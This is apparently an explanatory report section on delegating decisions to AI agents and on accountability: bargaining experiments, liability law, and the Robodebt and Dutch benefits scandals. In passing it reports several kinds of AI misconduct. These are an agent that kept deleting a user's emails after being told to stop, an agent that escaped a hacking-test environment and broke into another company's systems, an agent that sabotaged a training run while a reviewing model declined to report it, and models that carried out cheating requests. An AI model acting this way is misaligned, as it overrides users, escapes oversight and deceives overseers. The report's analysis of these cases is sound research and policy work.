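A user can also choose how much to hand over. *Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three kinds of help from the same AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, in a bargaining game with 243 people in groups of three. Each player held coloured chips, whose values were private and differed between players. On each of nine turns, one player proposed a swap and the others accepted or declined. Everyone played three games, one with each kind of help, and could ignore the help on any turn.

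| Arrangement | What the AI did | Share of the possible gain the group achieved | People who would choose it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, from an earlier experiment | Nothing | 53.7% | |
| Adviser | Recommended a move, which the player could change | 54.3% | 44% |
| Coach | Commented on the move the player had planned | 56.3% | 15% |
| Delegate | Made the move, and the player couldn't veto it | 62.1% | 19% |

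The remaining 21% wanted no AI. People thus preferred the adviser to the delegate, even though the adviser barely helped them and groups gained most with the delegate. The delegate's advantage is uncertain, however, because it is no longer statistically significant after a correction for testing several arrangements at once (p = 0.10).

Zhu and colleagues think human editing explains much of the difference. The delegate proposed large, uneven swaps that left both sides better off, while people tended to propose cautious, even ones. Players sent the adviser's offers unchanged only about 71% of the time. Players who never used the delegate for their own offers also seem to have benefited from it, because they received better offers from those who did. This result wasn't significant after correction either.

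People with a veto can therefore lose money by using it. But in this game the agent and the player had exactly the same measurable aim, and no airline or laptop maker had paid to influence the agent. If the agent had favoured a sponsor, the players' edits might have prevented bad swaps instead of spoiling good ones. The players also didn't know how capable the AI was, so their caution may have been reasonable.

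### When an imperfect agent is good enough

In Aghion and Tirole's model, a user was better off with even a poorly matched agent than with none. In *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment*, Herrmann, Qian and colleagues (2025) ask how much a user can rationally delegate to an agent whose beliefs and aims she is unsure of. Their answer depends on how accurate the agent's beliefs are, how well its aims match hers, and what options it has that she lacks.

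A version of one of their examples shows how a flawed agent can still be worth using. A ticket costs 45 cents and pays $1 if it rains. A woman who thinks rain is 50% likely expects to gain 5 cents by buying one. Her agent puts the chance at 60% whenever rain is coming and at 40% whenever it isn't. These estimates are far too close to 50%, but they lead the agent to buy only when rain is coming. If she lets it decide, she expects to gain 55 cents half the time, or 27.5 cents on average. If the ticket cost 90 cents, the agent would never buy, even when rain was coming and a ticket would gain her 10 cents. But whatever the price, she never does worse by delegating than by deciding alone.

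This works because she delegates only bets on rain. Herrmann and colleagues prove that to rationally let an agent make any decision whatsoever, she would have to find that its beliefs and preferences almost perfectly match what her own would be once she knew how it thinks. For a narrower task, the agent's better information or wider reach can make up for a considerable difference in aims. Wider reach also carries risks, because the agent may get into situations she would never have faced, such as a high-stakes negotiation with other software.

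The proofs assume that both parties are perfectly consistent, which neither people nor language models are. The user must also estimate how accurate and loyal her agent is. But the proofs support limiting what the agent may decide at all, a form of control that doesn't depend on her attention at the moment of purchase. Developers seem to want something similar. When Wu and colleagues asked them what would persuade them to give their coding agents more autonomy, they called for agents with clear limits, visible actions or actions that people can undo in more than half of their answers.

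### Overriding an agent, and forgetting how

Telling an agent to stop doesn't guarantee that it will. Yan describes a safety researcher who told an open-source agent to "confirm before acting". It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued after she told it to stop. Her instructions were only more text in the model's input. A control outside the model, such as withdrawing its access to the mailbox, would have been more reliable, although it wouldn't have restored the deleted messages.

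The person also has to recognise that something is going wrong. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that automation leaves people with the hardest cases while taking away the routine practice that would prepare them. Budzyń and colleagues reported a possible example in 2025 from four Polish endoscopy centres. Doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4% of bowel examinations before the centres introduced AI to help spot growths, and in 22.4% of the examinations they did without AI afterwards. The study was observational, so some other change may explain the drop.

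Experienced Claude Code users, by contrast, interrupted the agent more as they used it more. But many of them presumably learned to program before agents could do it for them. Someone who starts a job by supervising an agent may never learn enough to interrupt it usefully.

The coach in the bargaining game might help with this, because players had to form their own plan before they saw the AI's opinion. Zhu and colleagues suggest that planning first encourages more careful thought, but a single game can't show whether it preserves a skill. Fewer people wanted to use the coach again than any other arrangement.

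### When approval is real control

Approval gives a person control over a decision if they would refuse a bad proposal and the refusal would take effect. Suppose the mother is shown a $779 laptop to approve with her fingerprint. She can see that it costs less than $800, and she would refuse if it cost $1,200. But she can't see the better laptop that the ranking left out. She therefore controls how much she spends, while others still have a good deal of influence over which laptop she gets.

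More approval screens wouldn't change this, and they might make her less attentive. It would help more to have something to compare the proposal with, such as a review she had already read or the laptop another company's agent picks. Seeing the agent's criteria before it starts searching would also help, while they are still easy to change. If she can return the laptop within a month, she could reasonably skip the approval and judge the laptop once it arrives.

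An organisation can test whether its reviewers have control by occasionally sending them a proposal they should reject. If they approve it, that suggests the system has been making the decisions. Without such a test, the reviewers' signatures show only that they agreed, though they may still be blamed for mistakes in what they signed.

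## Who answers when a delegated decision goes wrong?

An employee who signs off a system's recommendation may take the blame for it without having had much control over it. When an agent acts alone, nobody may have looked at the decision at all. People who suffer from the result may want three different things:

- **An explanation** of what happened, from someone who has to give one.
- **Someone to blame**, meaning a person or organisation that caused the harm by doing something wrong.
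- **Someone who pays** for the loss.

An accountability gap exists when a decision causes harm and nobody can properly be made to explain it, answer for it or pay for it. People can get one of these without the others. An insurer pays for storm damage that nobody caused, and a company may settle a claim without explaining anything. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* warns that people often confuse responsibility with liability, the legal duty to compensate, and so overlook the duty to give an account.

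*Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022) uses the political scientist Mark Bovens's definition of accountability. Under this definition, an accountable party must explain and justify its conduct to a "forum", such as a court, a regulator or a journalist, which can ask questions, pass judgement and perhaps impose a penalty. Whoever sets up such an arrangement has to decide who answers, for what, to whom and in which circumstances. The party that answers may be the one with the money to pay or the knowledge to explain, even if it didn't cause the harm.

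### From many hands to the nearest human

In 1996 the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum named four barriers to accountability in a society that relies on computers. Cooper and colleagues, of whom she is one, argue that machine learning has made all four worse. Each barrier can apply to an agent that books a family's flights for the wrong dates:

| Barrier | What it obscures | With the wrong flights |
|---|---|---|
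| Many hands | Who caused the harm | The family, the agent provider, the model developer and the airline all contributed |
| Bugs | Whether anyone did something wrong | The provider treats occasional mistakes as unavoidable |
| The computer as scapegoat | Which people should answer | Everyone blames the AI |
| Ownership without liability | The link between blame and payment | The terms of service leave the risk with the customer |

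In the problem of many hands, several people each have some control. Matthias described a different problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004), in which nobody has enough control. He starts from the principle that we can fairly hold people responsible only if they knew the relevant facts and could have chosen to act differently. This principle usually works well for machines. Someone who burns down his house with an ordinary candle is responsible because he knew how candles behave, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible.

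A machine that learns as it operates may fit neither case. Matthias imagines a lift that adjusts itself to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour, making her miss an expensive meeting. The building's managers followed the manual. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted the delay, because the lift had changed its own settings since it left the factory. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be responsible, and calls this a responsibility gap. Most AI agents don't retrain themselves while they work, but their providers still can't predict how they will respond to every web page and request.

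When a delegated decision goes wrong, people tend to find someone to blame. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) compares the people who work with automated systems to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the driver, because they take the blame and so protect the technology's reputation. For example, in 1979, operators at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant switched off pumps that were cooling the reactor, and newspapers blamed human error. But the control room had no direct gauge for the cooling water, and managers had known for weeks about the clogged pipe that started the accident.

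In 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. A preliminary federal report later found that Uber's software had misidentified the pedestrian and that the car's built-in safety features were off whenever that software was driving. Prosecutors still decided not to charge Uber, and in 2023 the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment. She had been looking down and was partly to blame, but she had the least influence over how the car worked.

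Elish doesn't think operators always take the blame. When the Therac-25 radiation machine gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s, people blamed the manufacturer, not the technicians. Investigators had spent months on the case before it became public, and the technicians couldn't have seen the fault. Blame seems more likely to fall on operators when the news breaks at once and they appear to have had a chance to step in.

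An approval button makes the person who presses it appear to be in charge of the decision. Most of the programmers in Anthropic's experiment approved a dangerous command, yet an employer could discipline any one of them for it. An essay on AIhub adds that people in this position correct many of the system's errors before they cause harm, and that the system then gets the credit for being reliable.

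### Is the gap new?

As Matthias accepts, accidents that are nobody's fault are much older than AI. If a remotely controlled vehicle on Mars falls into a hole during a sandstorm, we don't blame the technician who was steering it from Earth with a 20-minute delay. Society absorbs the loss through taxes or insurance. Matthias worries that learning machines will make such cases common.

One reply is that a company that can't foresee a particular mistake can still foresee how often mistakes will happen. A provider doesn't know which family will get the wrong flights, but it may well know that one family in 200 will. It chose to sell the agent anyway, and people can judge that choice. Matthias concedes in a footnote that the lift's manufacturer might be responsible for selling it without proper warnings, but treats this as a separate question. For an AI agent, it seems to be the main question.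 The provider is to blame if the error rate was unreasonable. Otherwise, the family has suffered something like a rare side effect of a carefully tested medicine, and nobody needs to be at fault.

In an essay on responsible robotics, David Gunkel sorts responses to the responsibility gap into three groups. "Instrumentalism 2.0" treats even a learning machine as a tool, so people are always responsible for what it does. Machine ethics tries to give machines some moral capacities. Hybrid responsibility holds people and machines responsible together. The hybrid view describes shared control most accurately, but it could bring back the problem of many hands, because a company that shares responsibility with everyone else involved may end up not being held accountable. The tool view at least identifies a responsible person, though it may be the wrong person if the machine's user can't control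 it.

The law can also make people pay without blaming them. Employers pay for many of their employees' mistakes, and in many places dog owners pay for bites they couldn't have predicted. *Learning robots and human responsibility* (Marino and Tamburrini, 2006) discusses liability for damage as well as moral responsibility in the case of robots that nobody can fully predict. Legislators can decide who pays for an AI agent's mistakes without first settling who had control.

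These replies are convincing about payment and fairly convincing about explanation, since a provider can keep records of what its agent did. They leave some cases where nobody deserves blame, but that is tolerable if the victim gets an explanation and her money back. Whether she gets them depends on what terms companies can make her accept. Matthias told The Irish Times (2023) that closing the gap means tackling companies like Google and Apple.

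### Do people cheat more when they delegate?

A gap in responsibility may also tempt users who want a dishonest result but don't want to feel dishonest. They could give an agent a vague goal and not ask how the agent met it. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues tested this with a simple game in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (2025). Participants saw ten die rolls and earned one cent for each point they reported. Honest reports earned 35 cents in total, and reporting ten sixes earned 60.

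Some people reported the rolls themselves. The rest told a simple program how to report for them, using one of three interfaces. The first experiment had 597 participants, who had to use the method they were given, and the second had 801, who could choose whether to delegate. The results were nearly identical:

| How people reported | What they had to do | Share who were honest |
|---|---|---|
| By themselves | Enter each number | About 95% |
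| Explicit rules | State what the program should report for each roll | About 75% |
| Example data | Pick one of three sets of past reports for the program to learn from | About 50% |
| A goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

People cheated more when they could get a false report without explicitly asking for one. But the 15% figure probably exaggerates the effect, because only one of the dial's seven settings counted as honest. Someone who chose at random would have been counted as honest about 14% of the time, and someone who moved the dial one notch towards profit counted as a partial cheat. Köbis and colleagues got the same main results when they measured the numbers reported instead, so the ranking of the interfaces is more reliable than the exact percentages.

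Most people instruct today's agents in ordinary language. When 390 further participants did this, about a quarter asked for some cheating, roughly the same share as with explicit rules. They were no more likely to ask a machine to cheat than to ask a human. In a second game, people reported their earnings and paid a 35% tax that went to the Red Cross. They asked machines to declare 82.9% of their income and humans to declare 85%, a small but statistically significant difference.

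The human and machine agents differed much more in how often they carried out these requests. When a participant wanted full cheating in the die game, GPT-4, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied 98% of the time and Llama 3.3 79%. Across both games, human agents carried out only about 25% to 40% of such requests, even though refusing cost them money. A general reminder about fairness did little to stop most of the models. An explicit ban on misreporting worked best when placed at the end of the user's own message, but a user who wants to cheat is unlikely to put it there.

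These models are now old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The stakes were also tiny. Delegation doesn't always make people behave worse. *Delegation to artificial agents fosters prosocial behaviors in the collective risk dilemma* reports that people behaved better when they delegated in a game where a group has to contribute enough to avoid a shared loss. Committing in advance may help people cooperate there, whereas the die game rewarded each person individually for lying.

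The interface matters for accountability because it affects what evidence remains. A person who writes "report a six every time" leaves proof of her intention, but one who sets a dial to profit can say that she never asked for a lie, and the provider can say that the agent only did what she wanted. A court could still hold her responsible for the results that her goal made likely, but it would have to decide how much an ordinary user should have foreseen.

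### Who should pay for the $5,000 holiday?

In Wagman's holiday example, an agent booked a family's trip for the wrong weekend, with a distant hotel and no checked bags, though every company delivered what the agent had ordered. Wagman notes that under OpenAI's terms, merchants handle delivery and returns, and customers keep their usual rights to dispute a card payment. Those rights may help in some cases, but they don't make clear who bears the loss when the agent's judgement was at fault.

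She suggests deciding in advance who answers, for instance by asking which party can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. The legal scholar Guido Calabresi made this test famous in his 1970 work on accidents. It is meant to give the right party a reason to be careful next time.

If non-refundable flights cost $1,800 and the agent gets the dates wrong in one booking out of 200, the average loss is $9 per booking. These numbers are invented.

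| Who takes care | Cost per booking | Share of mistakes caught | Average loss avoided | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The provider has the agent confirm the dates first | $0.20 | 90% | $8.10 | $7.90 |
| The family checks every booking unprompted | $3.00 of their time | 50% | $4.50 | $1.50 |

The provider can prevent the mistake more cheaply than the family can. If the family bears the loss, the provider has little reason to spend the 20 cents except to protect its reputation. If the provider has to refund the flights, spending 20 cents saves it $8.10 in refunds. It would still refund about 90 cents per booking for the mistakes that got through, so it might raise its price by $1.10 to cover both costs. The family would be better off paying that than losing $9 on average.

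The answer changes with each part of the holiday and with each party that Wagman lists:

| Party | What it could have done | When it should probably pay |
|---|---|---|
| Family | Given clear dates and said how near the beach the hotel had to be | When it confirmed a wrong date, or left out something no agent could guess |
| Agent provider | Had the agent ask before it booked anything non-refundable | When the agent misread a clear request or failed to ask about a vague one |
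| Airline | Had its own agent state plainly that the new offer left out the bags | When the offer hid what it removed |
| Platform that ranked the hotels | Shown the distance to the beach | When the ranking or the listing concealed it |
| Payment firm | Compared the order with the family's signed mandate | When the order broke a condition that software could check |

The airline seems to be the party that could most easily have prevented the problem with the missing bags, because it knew exactly what its offer removed. The payment firm would have struggled to prevent most of the loss. It can tell that the family spent less than $5,000, but it would have to learn a great deal about them to know that the hotel was wrong, and few families would want that.

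The test is harder to apply than it looks in the table, because someone has to establish what went wrong. The provider usually holds the record of what the agent read and why it chose the flights. A workable rule might therefore make the provider pay unless its records show that the family gave or confirmed the wrong date. This would also discourage families from giving careless instructions because they expect a refund. But the provider could then ask users to confirm everything, which would move the risk back to those who approve requests without reading them closely.

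Wagman points to a precedent in the card industry. To encourage the move to chip cards, the industry shifted certain losses from counterfeit cards to whichever party had not adopted the chip. Nobody had to prove carelessness, and the rule gave shops and banks a strong reason to upgrade. She doubts that the companies now writing standards for agents will agree on something similar on their own, because each would prefer another party to bear the loss. Once a rule is clear, though, insurers can price the risk.

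### What current law provides

The best-known case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal about bad advice from a chatbot. After his grandmother died, Jake Moffatt asked the airline's chatbot about reduced fares. It answered that customers could apply for a refund within 90 days of the date on the ticket. The answer linked to a page that ruled out refunds after travel, and Air Canada refused to pay.

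The airline argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal took this to mean that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called it "a remarkable submission". The chatbot was part of the airline's website, so Air Canada had to take reasonable care that its answers were accurate. Moffatt had no reason to trust one part of the site over another. The tribunal awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages and 812.02 in total with interest and fees. (The two fares in the decision add up to $10 more than the tribunal's own total, so Moffatt seems to have received slightly too little.)

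Moffatt got the money but little explanation, because Air Canada never told the tribunal what kind of system the chatbot was. Barry Sookman's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) describes the decision as an incremental step from earlier cases about tools that companies had programmed in advance. The tribunal's decision doesn't bind other courts. Air Canada claimed that its contract protected it but didn't produce the relevant terms, so a better-prepared company might have a stronger defence.

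The case also helps the family less than it seems to. The airline had to stand by what its chatbot told a customer. By the same reasoning, the family may have to stand by what its holiday agent told the airline.

US contract law supports the same conclusion. Nearly every state has adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, a 1999 model law under which two "electronic agents" can form a contract even if no person knew of or reviewed what they did. The federal E-SIGN Act of 2000 likewise prevents anyone from rejecting a contract solely because an electronic agent helped make it, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it binds. The drafters had simple ordering systems in mind, and courts haven't yet settled what is attributable to a user when her agent misunderstands her. The model law lets a person undo some mistakes she makes when dealing with another party's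 electronic agent, such as typing 100 instead of 10 into a shop's system, if the agent gave her no chance to correct them, but it doesn't clearly cover a mistake by her own agent.

So the family is probably bound to pay the airline, and its best hope is a claim against the agent provider. California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm from arguing that the AI caused it autonomously. This addresses Nissenbaum's third barrier, the computer as scapegoat. But the law doesn't make anyone liable by itself. The family still has to show that the provider broke its contract or was careless, and the provider can still argue that it didn't cause the loss or that the family was partly at fault. US courts are also often reluctant to award damages for carelessness when the only harm is lost money.

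The European Union's new Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after December 9, 2026. ActuIA's *Agents IA* (2026) explains that the directive treats software as a product, and treats a company that develops an agent or sells it under its own brand as the manufacturer. If a defect in the agent causes harm that the directive covers, the company must pay even if it wasn't at fault, and its terms of service can't exclude that liability. Courts can order the company to disclose evidence, which can help explain what went wrong, and can presume a defect when the technology makes one too difficult to prove.

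It covers death, injury, recognised psychological harm, damage to private property and the loss of personal data, but not purely financial losses such as the cost of the holiday. Parents may have a strong claim if an agent orders their child the wrong medicine, but they need to rely on contract or consumer law if it wastes $5,000.

The European Commission also proposed an AI liability directive in 2022, which would have made it easier to prove that someone's fault in building or using an AI system caused harm, but it withdrew the proposal in 2025. Stanciuc (2026), in *Von der Leyen’s centrist allies clash over AI liability rules*, reports that Socialist and Green members of the European Parliament want such rules back, while the centre-right argues that the EU's AI Act is enough. But the AI Act mostly sets duties for companies, whereas a family with a bad booking needs a way to get its money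 back.

European rules address the problem of many hands inside the largest AI developers. According to the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), companies that follow the code must assign four kinds of responsibility for severe risks: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. They must also give the people responsible enough money, staff and information to do the job. This should make it easier to find out who decided what after a disaster, but it isn't designed for smaller errors such as a misbooked flight.

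### Why punishment doesn't deter an agent

Liability works partly by making people careful beforehand. Suppose a hotel offers a human travel agent $200 to recommend it. She has reason to refuse if

chance of being caught × what she would lose > what she would gain

If she has a 5% chance of losing a job worth $50,000 to her, her expected loss is $2,500, far more than the $200. The threat influences her decision even though nobody has punished her.

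An AI agent has nothing to put into the second term. DeBardeleben (2026) points out in *Accountability Asymmetry and Structural Trust in Autonomous AI Systems* that it has no career or professional standing to protect and that prison can't deter it. Engineers can retrain it, restrict it or switch it off after a mistake, which may well prevent the next one. But retraining changes the system from outside, whereas the travel agent changes her own behaviour because she cares about her future. Even an AI agent that correctly predicts a booking will ruin the family's weekend might still make it, if its goal rewards finishing the task.

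DeBardeleben illustrates this with an incident from July 2026. During an internal test of hacking skills, an OpenAI agent escaped its test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face later reconstructed about 17,600 actions over several days, none of which a person had individually directed. DeBardeleben focuses on the decisions people made beforehand, whereas Matthias might see a responsibility gap. OpenAI had told the agent to pursue advanced attacks, had made it less likely to refuse, and had relied on barriers that failed. In DeBardeleben's view, saying that the model "went rogue" misplaces the responsibility.

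He thinks trying to solve this by giving agents something to lose could make matters worse. An agent that wanted to keep running or protect its reputation might hide its mistakes or resist being switched off.

When autopilots or medical devices fail, we hold the companies that make and use them responsible rather than punishing the machines, and this mostly works. DeBardeleben agrees with much of this, but adds that a company's liability affects an agent only through what the company does in advance. The possibility of a lawsuit won't stop an agent from booking non-refundable flights unless the provider has already built in a check. He therefore wants one process to propose an action and a different one to approve it, with narrow permissions, full logs and a way to undo mistakes. But a second AI model isn't always an independent check. In a simulation by Anthropic, an AI agent sabotaged a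 training run that it opposed, and the AI model reviewing its work declined to report the sabotage because it shared the agent's objection.

Fear of punishment is only one reason human staff are a safeguard. The people who refused to cheat in Köbis and colleagues' experiments had no job to lose and gave up money by refusing, so apparently they just didn't want to cheat. A company that replaces staff with agents loses both the fear and the scruples, and has to substitute training and controls that it chooses itself. It has no reason to add these if it wants something improper done.

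### Where power and liability fall on different parties

For the holiday, the party with most control over a mistake often has the least to lose from it:

| Party | Control over the booking | What it risks in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Family | The goal, the budget and any approvals | Most of the $5,000 |
| Agent provider | The agent's instructions and when it asks | A claim that the family must prove, and some unhappy customers |
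| Model developer | How the model interprets requests | Usually less, as it may have no contract with the family |
| Platform that ranked the hotels | Which hotels the agent saw first | Little, if the listings were accurate |
| Bank | Whether the agent can use the account | Little, if it can pass the loss to the customer |

Some of this follows from treating an agent as its user's tool. That idea helped Perplexity when a US appeals court held that the customer, not the company, "accesses" Amazon. It protects the user's freedom to use an agent, but it also makes her the one who acted, even if the provider's servers determined every step. She has the formal authority and bears most of the loss, though the provider has much of the real authority.

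Contracts add to the imbalance because the companies write them. According to ActuIA, JPMorgan Chase warned on October 13, 2026 that customers who give an agent their login details will bear any resulting losses. The bank also blocks agents that use those details. A customer can avoid the risk by not sharing her password, so the rule makes some sense for stolen money. It makes less sense for a bad booking, which she often can't reasonably prevent.

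Making the party with control liable would also change how much control it wants. A provider that had to refund bad holidays would probably stop its agent from booking anything non-refundable, and might ask the family for more personal information so that the agent could choose better. A bank that had to refund them would have a stronger reason to block agents. Users would be safer, but they would have less say in what their agents may do and which agents they may use.

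Someone who runs an open-weight model on her own computer, by contrast, controls the agent's instructions but has no provider to claim against if it books the wrong weekend. The EU directive also doesn't cover free, open-source software that its makers supply outside any commercial activity.

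## What changes when governments delegate decisions to automated systems?

People who depend on a government benefit can't get it from another provider, whereas a family that loses money through a holiday agent's mistakes can stop using that agent. Benefit claimants also rarely have a say in whether a person or a machine handles their claims. They aren't the system's users, because it acts for the agency and makes decisions about them.

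### From the official at the counter to the designer

Rules never settle every case, so officials who meet the public have always had some freedom in applying them. The political scientist Michael Lipsky called these officials street-level bureaucrats and argued in 1980 that their decisions effectively become policy. *From Street-Level to System-Level Bureaucracies* (Bovens and Zouridis, 2002) describes how computers took much of this freedom away in two areas of Dutch government.

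| Stage | Student grants | Speeding fines |
|---|---|---|
| Street level | Officials knew many of the students and judged each case | A police officer could give a warning, and a prosecutor could lower or drop the fine |
| Screen level | By the early 1980s officials mostly pressed a button to accept the computer's decision | From 1990 cameras recorded the car, and a computer issued a fixed fine |
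| System level | Students enter their own data, and staff maintain the system | Staff improve the system and link it to those of other agencies |

When officials decided student grants themselves, the results were often unfair. They might give a girl a smaller grant than a boy because she could sew her own clothes. One head of department saw a student arrive by car and decided that anyone who could afford a car could pay for his own education. Automated decisions are free of such prejudices unless somebody builds them into the software. Bovens and Zouridis cite research in which decisions became legally sounder when software fully supported them. Most errors occurred where the software covered only part of a case and officials relied on it too much.

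But somebody still had to turn the law into software by defining vague terms, choosing which data to use and linking one agency's records to another's. A court later rejected how the designers of the student finance system had interpreted the rules on travel expenses. When a designer misreads a rule, the error affects everyone's case instead of only those handled by one official. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the officials who pressed the button kept formal authority over grants, but the designers had most of the real authority.

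The new systems could also be too rigid. A driver who proved that a speed sign was missing could once get the fine reduced, but the law behind the automated system no longer allowed this.

Bovens and Zouridis wanted parliaments to review how agencies translate laws into software, and wanted the public to be able to inspect the resulting decision trees. They also recommended hardship clauses, which let staff depart from the rules when the result would be plainly unjust. They limited their argument to agencies that process thousands of similar cases, and doubted whether it applied to work such as teaching or nursing.

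### Robodebt

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from 2015 to 2019, was meant to recover overpaid welfare benefits. Entitlements depended on a person's income in each fortnight, but the scheme often relied on yearly figures from the tax office. Services Australia, which now pays these benefits, says it used averaging when the tax data didn't match what a person had reported.

Suppose a woman is out of work and claims a benefit for half the year, then earns $2,000 a fortnight for the other half. She reports all this correctly and owes nothing. The system spreads her $26,000 yearly income evenly over 26 fortnights, so it treats her as having earned $1,000 a fortnight while she was out of work and calculates a debt that doesn't exist.

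The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) describes how averaging became the rule. Officials had seldom used it before, and usually only with the person's agreement and other evidence of regular income. In 2014, a compliance branch in the Department of Human Services, under pressure to find savings, proposed using it much more widely. The department's own analysis that year showed that just over 95% of averaged debts differed from the manually calculated figure. Lawyers and policy staff at the Department of Social Services warned that the plan was inconsistent with the law. Human Services then removed the words "averaging" and "smoothing" from its briefing. The proposal sent to cabinet ministers stated that the method of assessing income would not change.

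This supports Bovens and Zouridis, except that the people who mattered most were compliance officials rather than programmers. These officials wrote a policy proposal for ministers who wanted savings. An audit of the software alone might have found that it worked as intended.

Mortgage Business' *Royal commission finds Robodebt scheme cruel and crude* reports that the Australian government raised $1.73 billion in unlawful debts against more than 400,000 people. Canberra Daily's *Revealed* reports that the government collected over $750 million of this, and describes a former nurse in Melbourne who lost $11,500 from her bank account overnight even though she had agreed to a payment plan. Community Legal Centres Australia's *Robodebt Royal Commission report unravels systemic injustice, requiring urgent reform* recounts that the royal commission also heard from mothers whose children had died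 by suicide after receiving debt notices.

People could appeal to an independent tribunal, which ruled against averaging in many cases. But The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports the royal commission's finding that the department "felt free to reject the reasoning in those decisions". The department also chose not to take the cases to the tribunal's second tier, where the rulings would have become public. The New Daily's *Official never read key robodebt ruling* (2023) reports that the official who ran the department's internal reviews admitted she had never read a significant 2017 ruling against the debts. An appeal could therefore cancel one person's debt while the department kept using the same rule to raise thousands more.

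The Australian government stopped raising debts based solely on income averaging in November 2019. In 2020 it settled a class action and reduced to zero every debt that relied on averaging, according to *Robodebt Royal Commission* (2024), a summary by APRA, Australia's banking regulator.

The royal commission referred six people to the National Anti-Corruption Commission (NACC). In 2026 the NACC's *Operation Myrtleford* found that two senior officials had engaged in serious corrupt conduct. Mark Withnell had misled the Department of Social Services in 2015, and Serena Wilson had misled the ombudsman in 2017. The NACC cleared the other four, including Scott Morrison, a former prime minister who had signed an early version of the proposal as social services minister. It referred nobody for prosecution, partly because key admissions made during its investigation can't be used in a criminal court.

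Officials had seen both Robodebt's error rate and the legal advice, so it was hardly the kind of responsibility gap Matthias described. For four years, no one outside their departments was both able and willing to stop them.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, having staff review individual cases did not prevent serious harm. The Dutch tax authority paid parents a childcare allowance in advance and checked their claims later. From 2013 it used a self-learning model to score applications for risk, and staff examined the riskiest by hand. The Dutch Data Protection Authority found in 2020 that the model had used applicants' nationality in a discriminatory way, and later fined the tax authority €2.75 million. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that staff who examined a flagged application received no explanation of its score.

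The most damaging rule, which was simpler and older than the model, let the tax authority reclaim a whole year's allowance if parents couldn't document part of their childcare costs. A mother who had received €10,000 and couldn't prove she had paid €300 of her own share might have to repay all €10,000. Parliament had passed a strict law, the tax authority interpreted it as all or nothing, and the highest administrative court upheld this interpretation until October 2019. The law also had no general hardship clause, although Bovens and Zouridis had recommended such clauses in 2002.

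Early estimates put the number of wrongly treated parents at about 26,000, and the government has since recognised around 40,000. Many faced demands for tens of thousands of euros. Parents who objected often waited a long time for an answer and couldn't see the evidence against them. In 2017 a lawyer at the tax authority advised that it had wronged a group of parents and should compensate them, but her superiors didn't follow her advice.

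*Unprecedented Injustice*, a parliamentary committee's report of December 2020, concluded that the state had violated basic principles of the rule of law. It criticised ministers, civil servants, parliament and the administrative courts. Prime Minister Mark Rutte's government resigned the following month, though he also led the next one. Prosecutors decided not to open a criminal investigation. The government promised recognised victims at least €30,000 each.

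Robodebt was unlawful, but Dutch courts accepted the all-or-nothing rule for years. An automated system can therefore do great harm while judges consider it lawful.

### What carries over to AI agents

Both systems were much simpler than today's AI agents. Robodebt's central error was arithmetic, and the Dutch model only produced a score. Neither could read a letter, ask a question or plan its next step.

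An agent might have avoided Robodebt's mistake by asking for payslips. It could also take on decisions that older software couldn't. Bovens and Zouridis thought that laws with an "if/then" structure were easy to automate, but that laws that require an official to weigh several interests were not. A language model can produce a plausible answer under either kind of law, so an agency could now ask an agent how much support a disabled person reasonably needs.

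That flexibility makes the designers' choices harder to find. Robodebt's rule fits in one sentence, and the social policy professor Peter Whiteford had spotted its flaw by 2017, as he recalls in ANU Reporter's *Income averaging key source of mistaken Robodebt debts*. An agent has no decision tree to publish, and its instructions might be only to assess each person's needs fairly. Much of what it does would depend on its training, so an agency would have to publish test results as well as the instructions, such as how often the agent treats two claimants differently when only their nationality differs.

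Some problems carry over almost unchanged. One mistake can still affect everyone at once, a savings target can still influence the design, and staff can still approve results they don't understand.

Lazar and Cuéllar (2025), in *AI Agents and Democratic Resilience*, share Shariff's worry that agents won't resist improper orders as human staff sometimes do. Many officials went along with Robodebt, which suggests that human resistance is a weaker safeguard than it sounds. But others objected in writing, and their emails later helped the royal commission establish what had happened. If agents had done the officials' work, the commission might have had no objections to find.

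### What governments delegated in 2025 and 2026

Many of the best-documented government uses of AI still involve screening or advice. In January 2026 Britain chose Anthropic to help build an agent for its government website, starting with help for job seekers. In 2025 DOGE, the Trump administration's cost-cutting team, used a language model to flag contracts at the US Department of Veterans Affairs for cancellation. ProPublica reported that the program read only the opening part of each contract and sometimes got the contract's value badly wrong.

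Since January 2026, private companies in a six-state US pilot have also used AI to help decide whether Medicare, the public health insurance for older people, should pay for certain treatments. A clinician has to confirm each refusal, but the companies earn a share of the money saved. Lange would forbid this kind of conflict of interest in a loyal provider, and the patient cannot choose another provider.

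Australia is automating more decisions too. In *Safeguards are urgently needed to prevent a Robodebt repeat* (2026), Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, warns that staff have little power to override new tools in aged care and disability support. These tools aren't necessarily AI agents. According to an opinion piece in The New Daily (2026), a successful appeal leads only to a new assessment, after which the system decides again.

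### Albania's AI "minister"

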